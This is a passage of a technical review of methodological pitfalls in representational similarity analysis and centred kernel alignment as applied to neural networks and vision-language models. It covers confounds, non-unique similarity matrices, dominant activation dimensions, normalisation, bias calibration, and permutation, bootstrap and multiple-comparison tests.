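Networks trained on these images learned to use the pixel and ignore the rest. They classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance when it was absent. The original network did equally well in both cases. The two kinds of network relied on entirely different information, yet when the test images contained the pixel, their similarity matrices matched about as well as those of two ordinary networks.

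Two controls support this interpretation. When Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that the distances between their locations did not match the first network's, the RSA scores were much lower, but the networks still classified perfectly. When they removed the pixels from the test images, all the scores were low. The high score depended on an accidental match between distances in the image and distances between categories.

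The scores came from only 50 test images, the five most typical of each category, which probably made the match cleaner than it would be for a random sample. The researchers had also deliberately searched for pixel positions that would produce the match.

A further experiment, with brain recordings, better indicates what could happen by chance. The images belonged to six categories, such as human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand in a hierarchy, without using the brain data. Pixels for living things were close together, and those for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. When tested with the pixels present, these networks matched scans of human visual cortex about as well as networks trained on the ordinary photographs. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using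 representational similarity analysis*, gives *p* = 0.65 for the difference, though with about 30 networks in the comparison, this does not prove the scores were equal. Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower than those with the hierarchical placement.

The same paper shows that a score can depend heavily on which stimuli a researcher chooses. One artificial system compares points by the distance between them and another by the angle between them. In the first dataset, the points form two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). In the second, the clusters are centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the cosine between them is 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second, because (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction. As a result, the same two systems have highly correlated similarity matrices on the first dataset and weakly correlated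 ones on the second.

The captions in the missing-object task can make an attribute profile misleading in the same way. Showing every object in every cell equally often prevents an object's identity from being mistaken for its position. In photographs this mistake is likely, since birds tend to be near the top and grass near the bottom.

Crossing factors works only for properties the researcher has thought to vary. Including a competing target also requires guessing the confound, and it helps little if the two targets are nearly the same. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard errors in an ordinary regression are about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated targets. Adding images for which the two explanations predict different similarities is better. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) also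 recommends manipulating the images to remove confounds. This can work well, as in the pixel networks, where removing one pixel was enough to reveal the confound.

### One function, almost any similarity matrix

The networks above came out of ordinary training. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked a more general question: how much does a network's function determine its similarity matrix? They worked out the answer mathematically for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

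hidden activation *h* = *W*₁*x*

output = *W*₂*h*

In a linear network with hidden activation *h* = *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*h*, *W*₁ can be replaced with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ for any invertible matrix *Q*. The output stays the same for every input because *Q*⁻¹ undoes *Q*. But the dot product of two hidden activations changes from *h*ᵀ*h*′ to *h*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qh*′. In general, the dot product stays the same for every pair only if *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

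A two-unit hidden layer makes this concrete. One unit is +1 for objects on the left and −1 for objects on the right, and the other is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Let *Q* multiply the side unit by 3, while the next layer divides by 3. The cosine similarity of two trials becomes

(9 × product of their side values + product of their colour values) / 10

In a large set of crossed trials, side scores 0.99 and colour scores 0.11. If *Q* multiplies the colour unit by 3 instead, the scores reverse. The network's output is identical in both cases. A linear probe would decode side and colour perfectly in either case, and patching the side unit from another run would have the same effect on the output.

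Braun and colleagues derived all the weight settings that minimise the squared error on the training data, assuming the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. With no further constraint, the hidden activations can form almost any pattern that keeps the information needed for the output. To illustrate this, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still gave every item its correct place in a hierarchy.

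Some constraints do fix the similarity matrix:

| Among the weights with the lowest error, choose those with | Is the similarity matrix unique? | Which robustness favours it? |
|---|---|---|
| No further constraint | No | – |
| The smallest overall input–output matrix *W*₂*W*₁ | No | Noise in the inputs |
| The smallest hidden activations and output weights | Yes | Noise in the weights |
| The smallest weights in both layers | Yes | Noise in inputs and weights, under certain conditions |

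The last two constraints generally give different matrices, but they agree if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So two networks can compute the same function and still match imperfectly, even if each has a unique matrix. Good performance on new data does not narrow the possibilities either, because solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can also have almost arbitrary hidden activations.

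The mathematics covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. In a stricter test, they made changes that kept the network's function exactly the same, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections, which alter the similarity matrix but cannot affect the output.

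These results show what is possible, not what training usually produces. After ordinary training from small initial weights, the digit network's similarity matrix reflected the ten digits. The elephants appeared only after a deliberate search. Large models usually train with a penalty on weight size. This may discourage needlessly elaborate activations, but there is no proof that it gives a transformer a unique similarity matrix.

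The equivalent in a transformer is a head that reads a small component of the residual stream through large query or key weights. Position could then have a low alignment score in a layer where it decides the answer. Crossed factors and competing targets do not help detect this, because the similarities do not depend on the weights that later layers use to read the activations. Patching can help because its effect passes through those weights.

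### Shifting a position code around a circle

In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that a much milder change than the artificial elephant-shaped activations can alter a similarity matrix without affecting what the network can do. In their simplest example, the stimulus is a direction on a circle, and four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions shift together by an angle *φ*, a linear readout can still recover the stimulus perfectly, whatever *φ* is.

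With stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, opposite stimuli always have a similarity of 0, and neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of sin *φ* × cos *φ*. If *φ* is 45°, neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, and the alignment score is 1 against a target that falls with distance. If *φ* is 0°, each stimulus activates one neuron and every pair has a similarity of 0. The alignment score is undefined in this case, and with a little noise it would be near zero. A position profile could differ this much between two networks that encode position equally well.

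Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the effect in trained networks too. They trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two images 25° apart correlated at 0.76 with the estimated size of the shift. The reconstruction error had almost no relation to it (0.03).

A denser code reduces the problem. For broadly tuned neurons in multiples of four, the similarity can vary by

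(2/*n*) × tan(π/*n*)

This is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.025 for 16. But the variation stays larger if each neuron responds to only a narrow range, or if many neurons come to share a few preferred directions. In one simulation, 15 neurons came to share four preferred directions during training.

The equivalence is not exact for VLMs, because positions in an image do not form a circle and a question about "left" gives some of them a special meaning. The equivalence is still a reason to test objects at many positions. With only four cells, the score could depend on how the cells happen to line up with the way the model encodes position, whereas a finer set of positions would show how similarity changes with distance.

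### Replies in defence of RSA

Much of the criticism concerns comparisons between two complex systems, such as a network and a brain. Dujmović and colleagues write that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se" and recommend targets that follow from clear hypotheses. Most of the work on transformers uses such targets, which avoids comparing two poorly understood systems. But a clear hypothesis does not prevent mimicry, as the captions show.

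Another reply is that a high score often reflects something real. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues note that easy features affect the network's behaviour, and that networks trained on both easy and hard features resemble those trained only on easy ones because they share part of their computation. It would be a mistake to assume that the dominant feature is the only one that matters. On this view, the position peaks in Qwen2-VL are informative, but the absence of a peak is much less so.

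A more technical defence is that the similarity matrix contains more information than a single score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a linear decoder as revealing one projection of the activations, while the full distance matrix captures what is available in any linear projection, provided the activations are first transformed so that the noise is equal in every direction. In the example with 50% and 5% of the variance, the hard feature is still in the matrix, and a regression on raw similarities could find it.

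The size of a signal also has a clearer meaning in a brain than in a transformer. Neurons are noisy, so a weak signal is harder for other neurons to detect. A transformer produces nearly the same activations each time it processes the same input, and a later layer can amplify a small component with little loss. Other information in the residual stream can still interfere with that component, but there is no natural noise level for judging whether it is too small to use.

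Some defenders argue on philosophical grounds that the similarity structure is the representation, so two systems with the same structure represent the world in the same way. Philosophers debated this in the 1990s. Paul Churchland held that one could compare minds by the relative positions of their concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that two people could place "dog" at the same point on axes that mean different things, such as size and speed for one person and usefulness and furriness for the other. Dujmović and colleagues add that the similarity between two systems changes with the stimuli, which makes it harder to treat as a fact about the systems themselves. The philosophical defense is irrelevant to tracing object position through a VLM, because researchers want to know which property of the image the activations depend on.

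The most practical way to guard against misleading scores is to test the method on data with a known answer. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* did this by simulating data with neural networks and resampling real brain recordings, and found that its procedures for comparing models gave valid conclusions. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls such model recovery simulations the gold standard. A researcher generates data from each candidate model in turn and checks whether the analysis picks the right one. Researchers who have tested neural network models of the brain this way have mostly used noiseless activations as the simulated data, which makes the test easier than comparing models on real brain data.

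Researchers studying a transformer could do the same before interpreting a profile. They would create artificial activations that encode only the object's position, only its colour and shape, or only the words in the prompt, then add variation like that in the real model. If the scores did not distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to change the images or prompts before drawing conclusions.

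## Cosine similarity, dominant dimensions and significance tests

Artificial activations for such a test should include a few dimensions with much larger values than the rest, which the small examples so far have left out. Many transformers have such dimensions in their residual stream. A dot product sums the products of matching coordinates in two vectors, so one very large coordinate can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. How much this damages an alignment score depends mainly on whether the large coordinate varies between trials.

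### Constant and varying coordinates

Take the four trials from the worked example (left or right, red or blue), whose activation vectors have length 1. Add one more coordinate and set it to 10 in every trial. Every dot product rises by 100 and every squared length becomes 101, so

new cosine = (100 + old cosine) / 101

When the trial vectors all share one very large entry, similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.9990, 0.9921 and 0.9911. The trials then look nearly identical, as *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows for any vectors with such an entry. But position still scores 0.99 and colour still scores −0.40, because a linear rescaling leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the same is true of Spearman correlation.

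There are two exceptions. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for running these models, rounds 0.9921 and 0.9911 to the same value, so researchers should compute similarities at higher precision. The rescaling is also no longer linear if the original vectors differ in length. In that case, with a very large constant coordinate, cosine similarity ranks pairs by the Euclidean distance between the original vectors, not by the angle between them.

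A coordinate that varies for an unrelated reason does far more harm. Suppose a researcher runs each of the four trials with two wordings of the prompt, and the extra coordinate is 3 for one wording and −3 for the other. The position score over the 28 pairs is 0.99 without that coordinate. When it is included, every pair of trials with the same wording has a similarity above 0.9, and every pair with different wordings has a similarity of −0.8 or lower. The position score drops to −0.12, although the part of the activations that encodes side has not changed.

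### Dominant dimensions in language models and VLMs

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both kinds of coordinate in four language models. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In one layer of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of the average cosine similarity. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. In early layers, removing a dimension usually made almost no difference.

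The problem grew with depth, so it distorted layer profiles. Earlier studies had found that similarities between words matched human judgements much less closely in the final layers, which suggested that these layers discard word meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel put all dimensions on the same scale, the match stayed good through all the layers. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

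Dominant dimensions vary widely in strength across newer models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with such large values, one or two directions explained 50–90% of the variance.

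*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) measured image tokens in 25 VLMs, using 300 photographs for each. It checked the few dimensions where the underlying language model has its extreme values, looking for values at least 1,000 times the typical size. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had none, with peaks of 388 and 237 times the typical size. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had them in 52% of the photographs, usually on a single token, so in that model these dimensions vary between photographs in a way that harms cosine similarity comparisons.

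Less extreme values can matter too. In 21 of the 25 models, at least 83% of image tokens had a value on one of these dimensions at least 20 times the token's root mean square. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, like Qwen2-VL-7B, such a value accounts for at least 20²/3,584 = 11% of the token's squared length.

Text tokens are less of a concern because the extreme values usually appear at the first token or an early delimiter, whatever the input. RSA at the last token avoids those positions. But commas are delimiters, so the ones in the caption are worth checking for extreme values before interpreting their profile.

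### Dimensions that the next layer ignores

Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers* (Robinson, Conwell and Bonner, 2024) found that in early layers these weights were close to zero for about 45% of the dimensions in a CLIP vision transformer and 97% in Llama-2. RSA on the raw residual stream counts those dimensions in full. Multiplying the activations by the next layer's per-dimension weights before computing similarities would better reflect what that layer reads.

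Robinson and colleagues also divided CLIP's dimensions into three groups: those with near-zero weights, those that mainly reflect the image, and those that mainly reflect the position vectors added to the patches. The position-dominated group resembled activity in early visual cortex more than activity in higher visual areas. The near-zero group matched activity in the higher areas slightly better than the image-dominated group did. A single score for a whole layer averages over these differences. In an encoder of this type, a high position score could come largely from dimensions whose values change little from image to image.

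### Long image tokens

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but the longer a vector is, the less a later addition changes its direction. *MiX* (2026) measured the inputs to Qwen2-VL-7B's language model for one image of an invoice and found that the values in image tokens were about 34 times larger than those in text tokens. Suppose a layer adds a vector as long as a typical text token, at right angles to what is already there. The addition makes up half of the new squared length at a text token, but less than 0.1% at an image token. Position information that the language model adds to image tokens could therefore be hard to detect with RSA even if later layers use it.

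*Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that large image-token norms also weaken the model's own use of position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens typically had norms 10 to 100 times those of text tokens, and 1,000 times in extreme cases. Shuffling the image tokens lowered scores on four benchmarks by only 0.2 to 2.74 percentage points. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with smaller image-token norms, its accuracy on synthetic spatial questions rose from 56.6% to 59.3%.

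The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the benchmark questions need little spatial information, and shuffling leaves intact any position information that the encoder has put into the tokens. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Qi and colleagues reason that longer token vectors produce larger attention scores, but LLaVA's language model rescales every vector to a standard size before computing queries and keys. The gain from retraining suggests that vector length matters, but the gain is small, and accuracy fell on one of the six question types.

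### Centring, standardising and ranking

Several transformations reduce the influence of dominant dimensions:

- Centring subtracts each dimension's average over all trials.
- Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation.
- Whitening goes further and removes correlations between dimensions, so that every independent direction has the same variance.

The table applies them to the eight trials with two wordings.

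| Activations | Position score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra coordinate | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| With the extra coordinate | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Centred | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Standardised | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Whitened | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Centring has no effect here, because the extra coordinate already has an average of zero. Standardising restores the position score, but it also gives colour the same score as position, although side had eight times the weight of colour in the original activations. This is because the standardised score measures roughly how many dimensions vary with each property, rather than how much the property shapes the activations. Both measures are valid, but standardised and raw profiles are not comparable.

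Whitening can destroy the similarity structure. After centring, 1,600 trials span at most 1,599 dimensions. If the activations have 3,584 dimensions and all the trials differ, full whitening normally makes every pair equally similar. Neuroscientists usually avoid this by whitening with respect to measurement noise, which a transformer does not have.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising gave the most consistent improvement. Centring worked in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied strongly. The choice still matters for newer models. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) reports that one measure of similarity between language models was surprisingly low without standardising, especially for Llama models.

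Spearman correlation, which replaces numbers with their ranks, can be used at two points in the analysis. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked the coordinates within each activation vector, which limits the influence of any one dimension. Most RSA studies instead rank the similarities when they compare the two matrices. This allows for a nonlinear relation between the matrices but does not remove the influence of a dominant dimension. In the example, adding the extra coordinate lowers the Spearman score for position from 0.89 to 0.29.

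Spearman correlation can also be too high for targets made of ones and zeros, because they have many ties. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, it was higher for two simple category targets than for the target that had generated the data. Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that gives no credit for ties, was highest for the correct target. The choice of correlation therefore matters when a researcher compares a same-cell target with one graded by distance.

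Regression on several targets is the most precise remedy if the researcher knows what the dominant dimension responds to. With a third target for wording, a regression on the raw similarities recovers the 8:1 ratio of side to colour exactly, but both weights are a tenth of their original size because the squared length of the vectors has risen from 1 to 10.

The easiest check is to compute the profile with and without standardising. If the peak moves to another layer, a few dimensions are probably responsible.

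### Centred kernel alignment

Many researchers compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA. The linear version starts from centred activations and uses dot products in place of cosines. If *A* is the table of dot products for one system and *B* the table for the other,

CKA = (sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ) / √((sum of *A*ᵢⱼ²) × (sum of *B*ᵢⱼ²))

The sums run over all entries, including the diagonal. To compare a layer with a hypothesis, a researcher can compute *B* from vectors that have a 1 for the object's cell and 0 elsewhere. Long vectors affect CKA more than they affect an alignment score based on cosines, and dominant dimensions affect both.

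The standard estimate of CKA can be high for unrelated data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared independent sets of random activations and got CKA scores approaching 0.8 when there were many more dimensions than trials, while RSA scores stayed near zero. The bias in CKA comes mainly from the diagonal, which RSA leaves out.

For two unrelated sets with *d* equally important dimensions and *n* trials, the expected value is roughly

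(*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*)

With 3,584 dimensions and 1,600 trials, the bias is 0.69. It should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions. It is also small when one of the two systems is a simple target. For four cells, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.04. The bias therefore mainly affects comparisons between two layers or two models.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score with a known maximum. They shuffle the trials of one system many times, find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and compute

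calibrated score = (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if this is negative

A score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.70 thus becomes 0.17.

Calibration weakens some of the evidence that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. With a measure based on which inputs are nearest neighbours, the correlation hardly changed (0.85 before, 0.84 after). Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from model size.

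Others correct the bias mathematically. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a correction for brain recordings, which cover only some of the neurons and some of the possible stimuli. Transformer researchers can record every dimension, so only the sampling of inputs biases their estimates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that CKA has no unbiased estimator, but that a related distance measure does.

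### Why ordinary p-values fail

The 1,600 trials of the 2 × 2 missing-object dataset form 1,279,200 pairs. An ordinary significance test treats these pairs as independent, so an alignment score of 0.002 would count as significant. But each trial appears in 1,599 pairs, so one unusual activation changes all of them. For an average over pairs, the ordinary standard error can be too small by a factor of up to about 40, the square root of 1,599.

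Even when the standard error is right, an ordinary significance test underestimates how often high scores occur by chance. For example, if the activations fall into four equal groups unrelated to the object's cell, the scores have a long upper tail, and the test gives *p* < 0.001 about eight times as often as it should.

Many of the 1,600 trials may also be duplicates. Four given objects can fill a 2 × 2 grid in 24 ways, any of the four can be the missing one, and a caption can name the other three in six orders, which makes 576 distinct trials. Unless something else varied, at least 1,024 trials exactly repeat others, and these repeats add no information because a deterministic model processes the same input the same way each time.

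### Permutation tests over trial labels

A permutation test avoids these problems by measuring what chance produces on the actual data:

1. Compute the alignment score.
2. Shuffle the trial labels, so that each activation gets the position label of a random trial. This reorders the rows and columns of the target similarity matrix together.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times and count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.
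5. The *p*-value is (1 + this count) / (*K* + 1).

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses this formula with 5,000 shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. With 200, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201. Shuffling takes little compute because the model similarity matrix stays the same. Shuffling individual entries of the matrix would be a mistake because it would again treat the pairs as independent.

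The shuffle has to preserve any groups in the data, so repeated copies of a trial should move together. To test for position in the missing-object task, a researcher could swap position labels only among trials with the same missing object. Each shuffled dataset then keeps the relation between objects and captions and breaks only the link between position and activations.

Researchers use a bootstrap to test whether activations match position better than colour, because a permutation test cannot show this. As Nili and colleagues explain, shuffling simulates the case where activations are unrelated to the labels, whereas the comparison needs a null hypothesis that both targets match equally well.

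### Error bars and noise ceilings

A bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary with a new sample of stimuli. The researcher draws 1,600 trials at random from the existing 1,600, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. The spread of the scores over many draws gives the standard error. A trial drawn twice forms a pair with itself, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* excludes these pairs, like those on the diagonal. If the dataset contains exact copies of trials, the researcher should resample the distinct trials and include all the copies of each one every time it is drawn.

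To compare position with colour, the researcher computes both scores on each draw and subtracts one from the other. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the two scores probably differ for new images of the same kind. The result does not extend to new colours and shapes, because every draw contains the same four objects.

The affordance study instead sampled 90% of the stimuli without replacement, which avoids pairing a stimulus with itself. But these samples overlap so much that the spread of the resulting estimates is only about a third of the true standard error, so it has to be multiplied by three.

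A score also needs an upper reference point, called the noise ceiling, which is the highest score any target could be expected to reach given the noise in the data. In brain research, the noise is usually the variation between people. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) gets an upper estimate of the ceiling by correlating each person's matrix with the average over everyone, and a lower estimate by leaving that person out of the average. The upper estimate is too high because the average includes the person's own data.

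A single transformer has no such variation, but the images for one combination of missing object and cell still differ in where the other objects are. To get a similar ceiling, a researcher could average the similarities for each pair of combinations over half of the images and use these averages as a target for the other half. If differences between combinations explain half of the variance in similarity, the ceiling is about √0.5 = 0.71, so a position score of 0.6 is about 85% of the ceiling.

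A score below the ceiling means that the target misses something systematic. For example, a pure cell code on the 3 × 3 grid would score below a ceiling of 1 only because the target is wrong about distance.

### Testing whether two peaks fall in different layers

The three-stage account of the missing-object task depends on position peaking before features at the last token. A bootstrap can test this order. On each draw, the researcher uses the same resampled trials at every layer, finds the layers where position and features peak, and subtracts the position layer from the feature layer. If the middle 95% of these differences lies above zero, the order is unlikely to be due to the particular images used.

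The peak layer can vary widely when a profile is flat near its maximum. A steadier measure is the change in each score between two layers chosen in advance, such as 19 and 25. If the position score falls by more than the feature score does, or falls while the feature score rises, the balance has shifted towards features. Comparing changes also avoids comparing the absolute scores of two targets with different maximum scores.

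Agreement between models is a separate kind of evidence. Position peaks first in all seven of Assouel and colleagues' models. If either order were equally likely in each model and the models were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 128. The true probability is higher because the four Qwen models are not independent.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 28 layers raises the score even if there is no effect. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks and found that the maximum kept rising as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. To correct for this, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest shuffled score, and compare the real peak with these maxima. Correcting each layer separately was not enough.

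EEG researchers face a similar problem with neighbouring time points. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) sums the test statistics over each run of adjacent significant points and compares the total with the largest total from each shuffle. The same test would suit runs of adjacent layers. A significant run shows that an effect lies somewhere within it, but not exactly where the effect begins.

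### Testing 784 heads

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each. If no head encoded position, about 39 of the 784 would still pass a test at the 5% level, and testing colour as well would add another 39. A figure that highlights a few dozen "position heads" is therefore weak evidence without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/784 = 0.000064. A permutation test needs at least 15,679 shuffles to reach such a small *p*-value. A more practical method is to record the highest score of any head in each shuffle. A head passes if its real score exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles, so 1,000 shuffles are plenty. Unlike Bonferroni correction, this method also accounts for the similarity between heads. Yang and colleagues used this kind of threshold for patching scores.

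A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Nili and colleagues do this when comparing many targets. At a rate of 5%, about five of every 100 heads that pass would be false positives on average. That is acceptable for choosing heads to patch, but too lenient for a claim about one particular head.

With 1,600 trials, many heads may pass even the strict test with very low scores. In Gröger and colleagues' study, all 204 pairs of models were significantly similar, including those with small calibrated scores. Once a head has passed, the size of its score therefore matters more than its *p*-value. The highest scores in a scan are also too high on average, because chance variation affects which heads score highest. Choosing the heads on half of the distinct trials and reporting their scores on the other half removes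 this bias.
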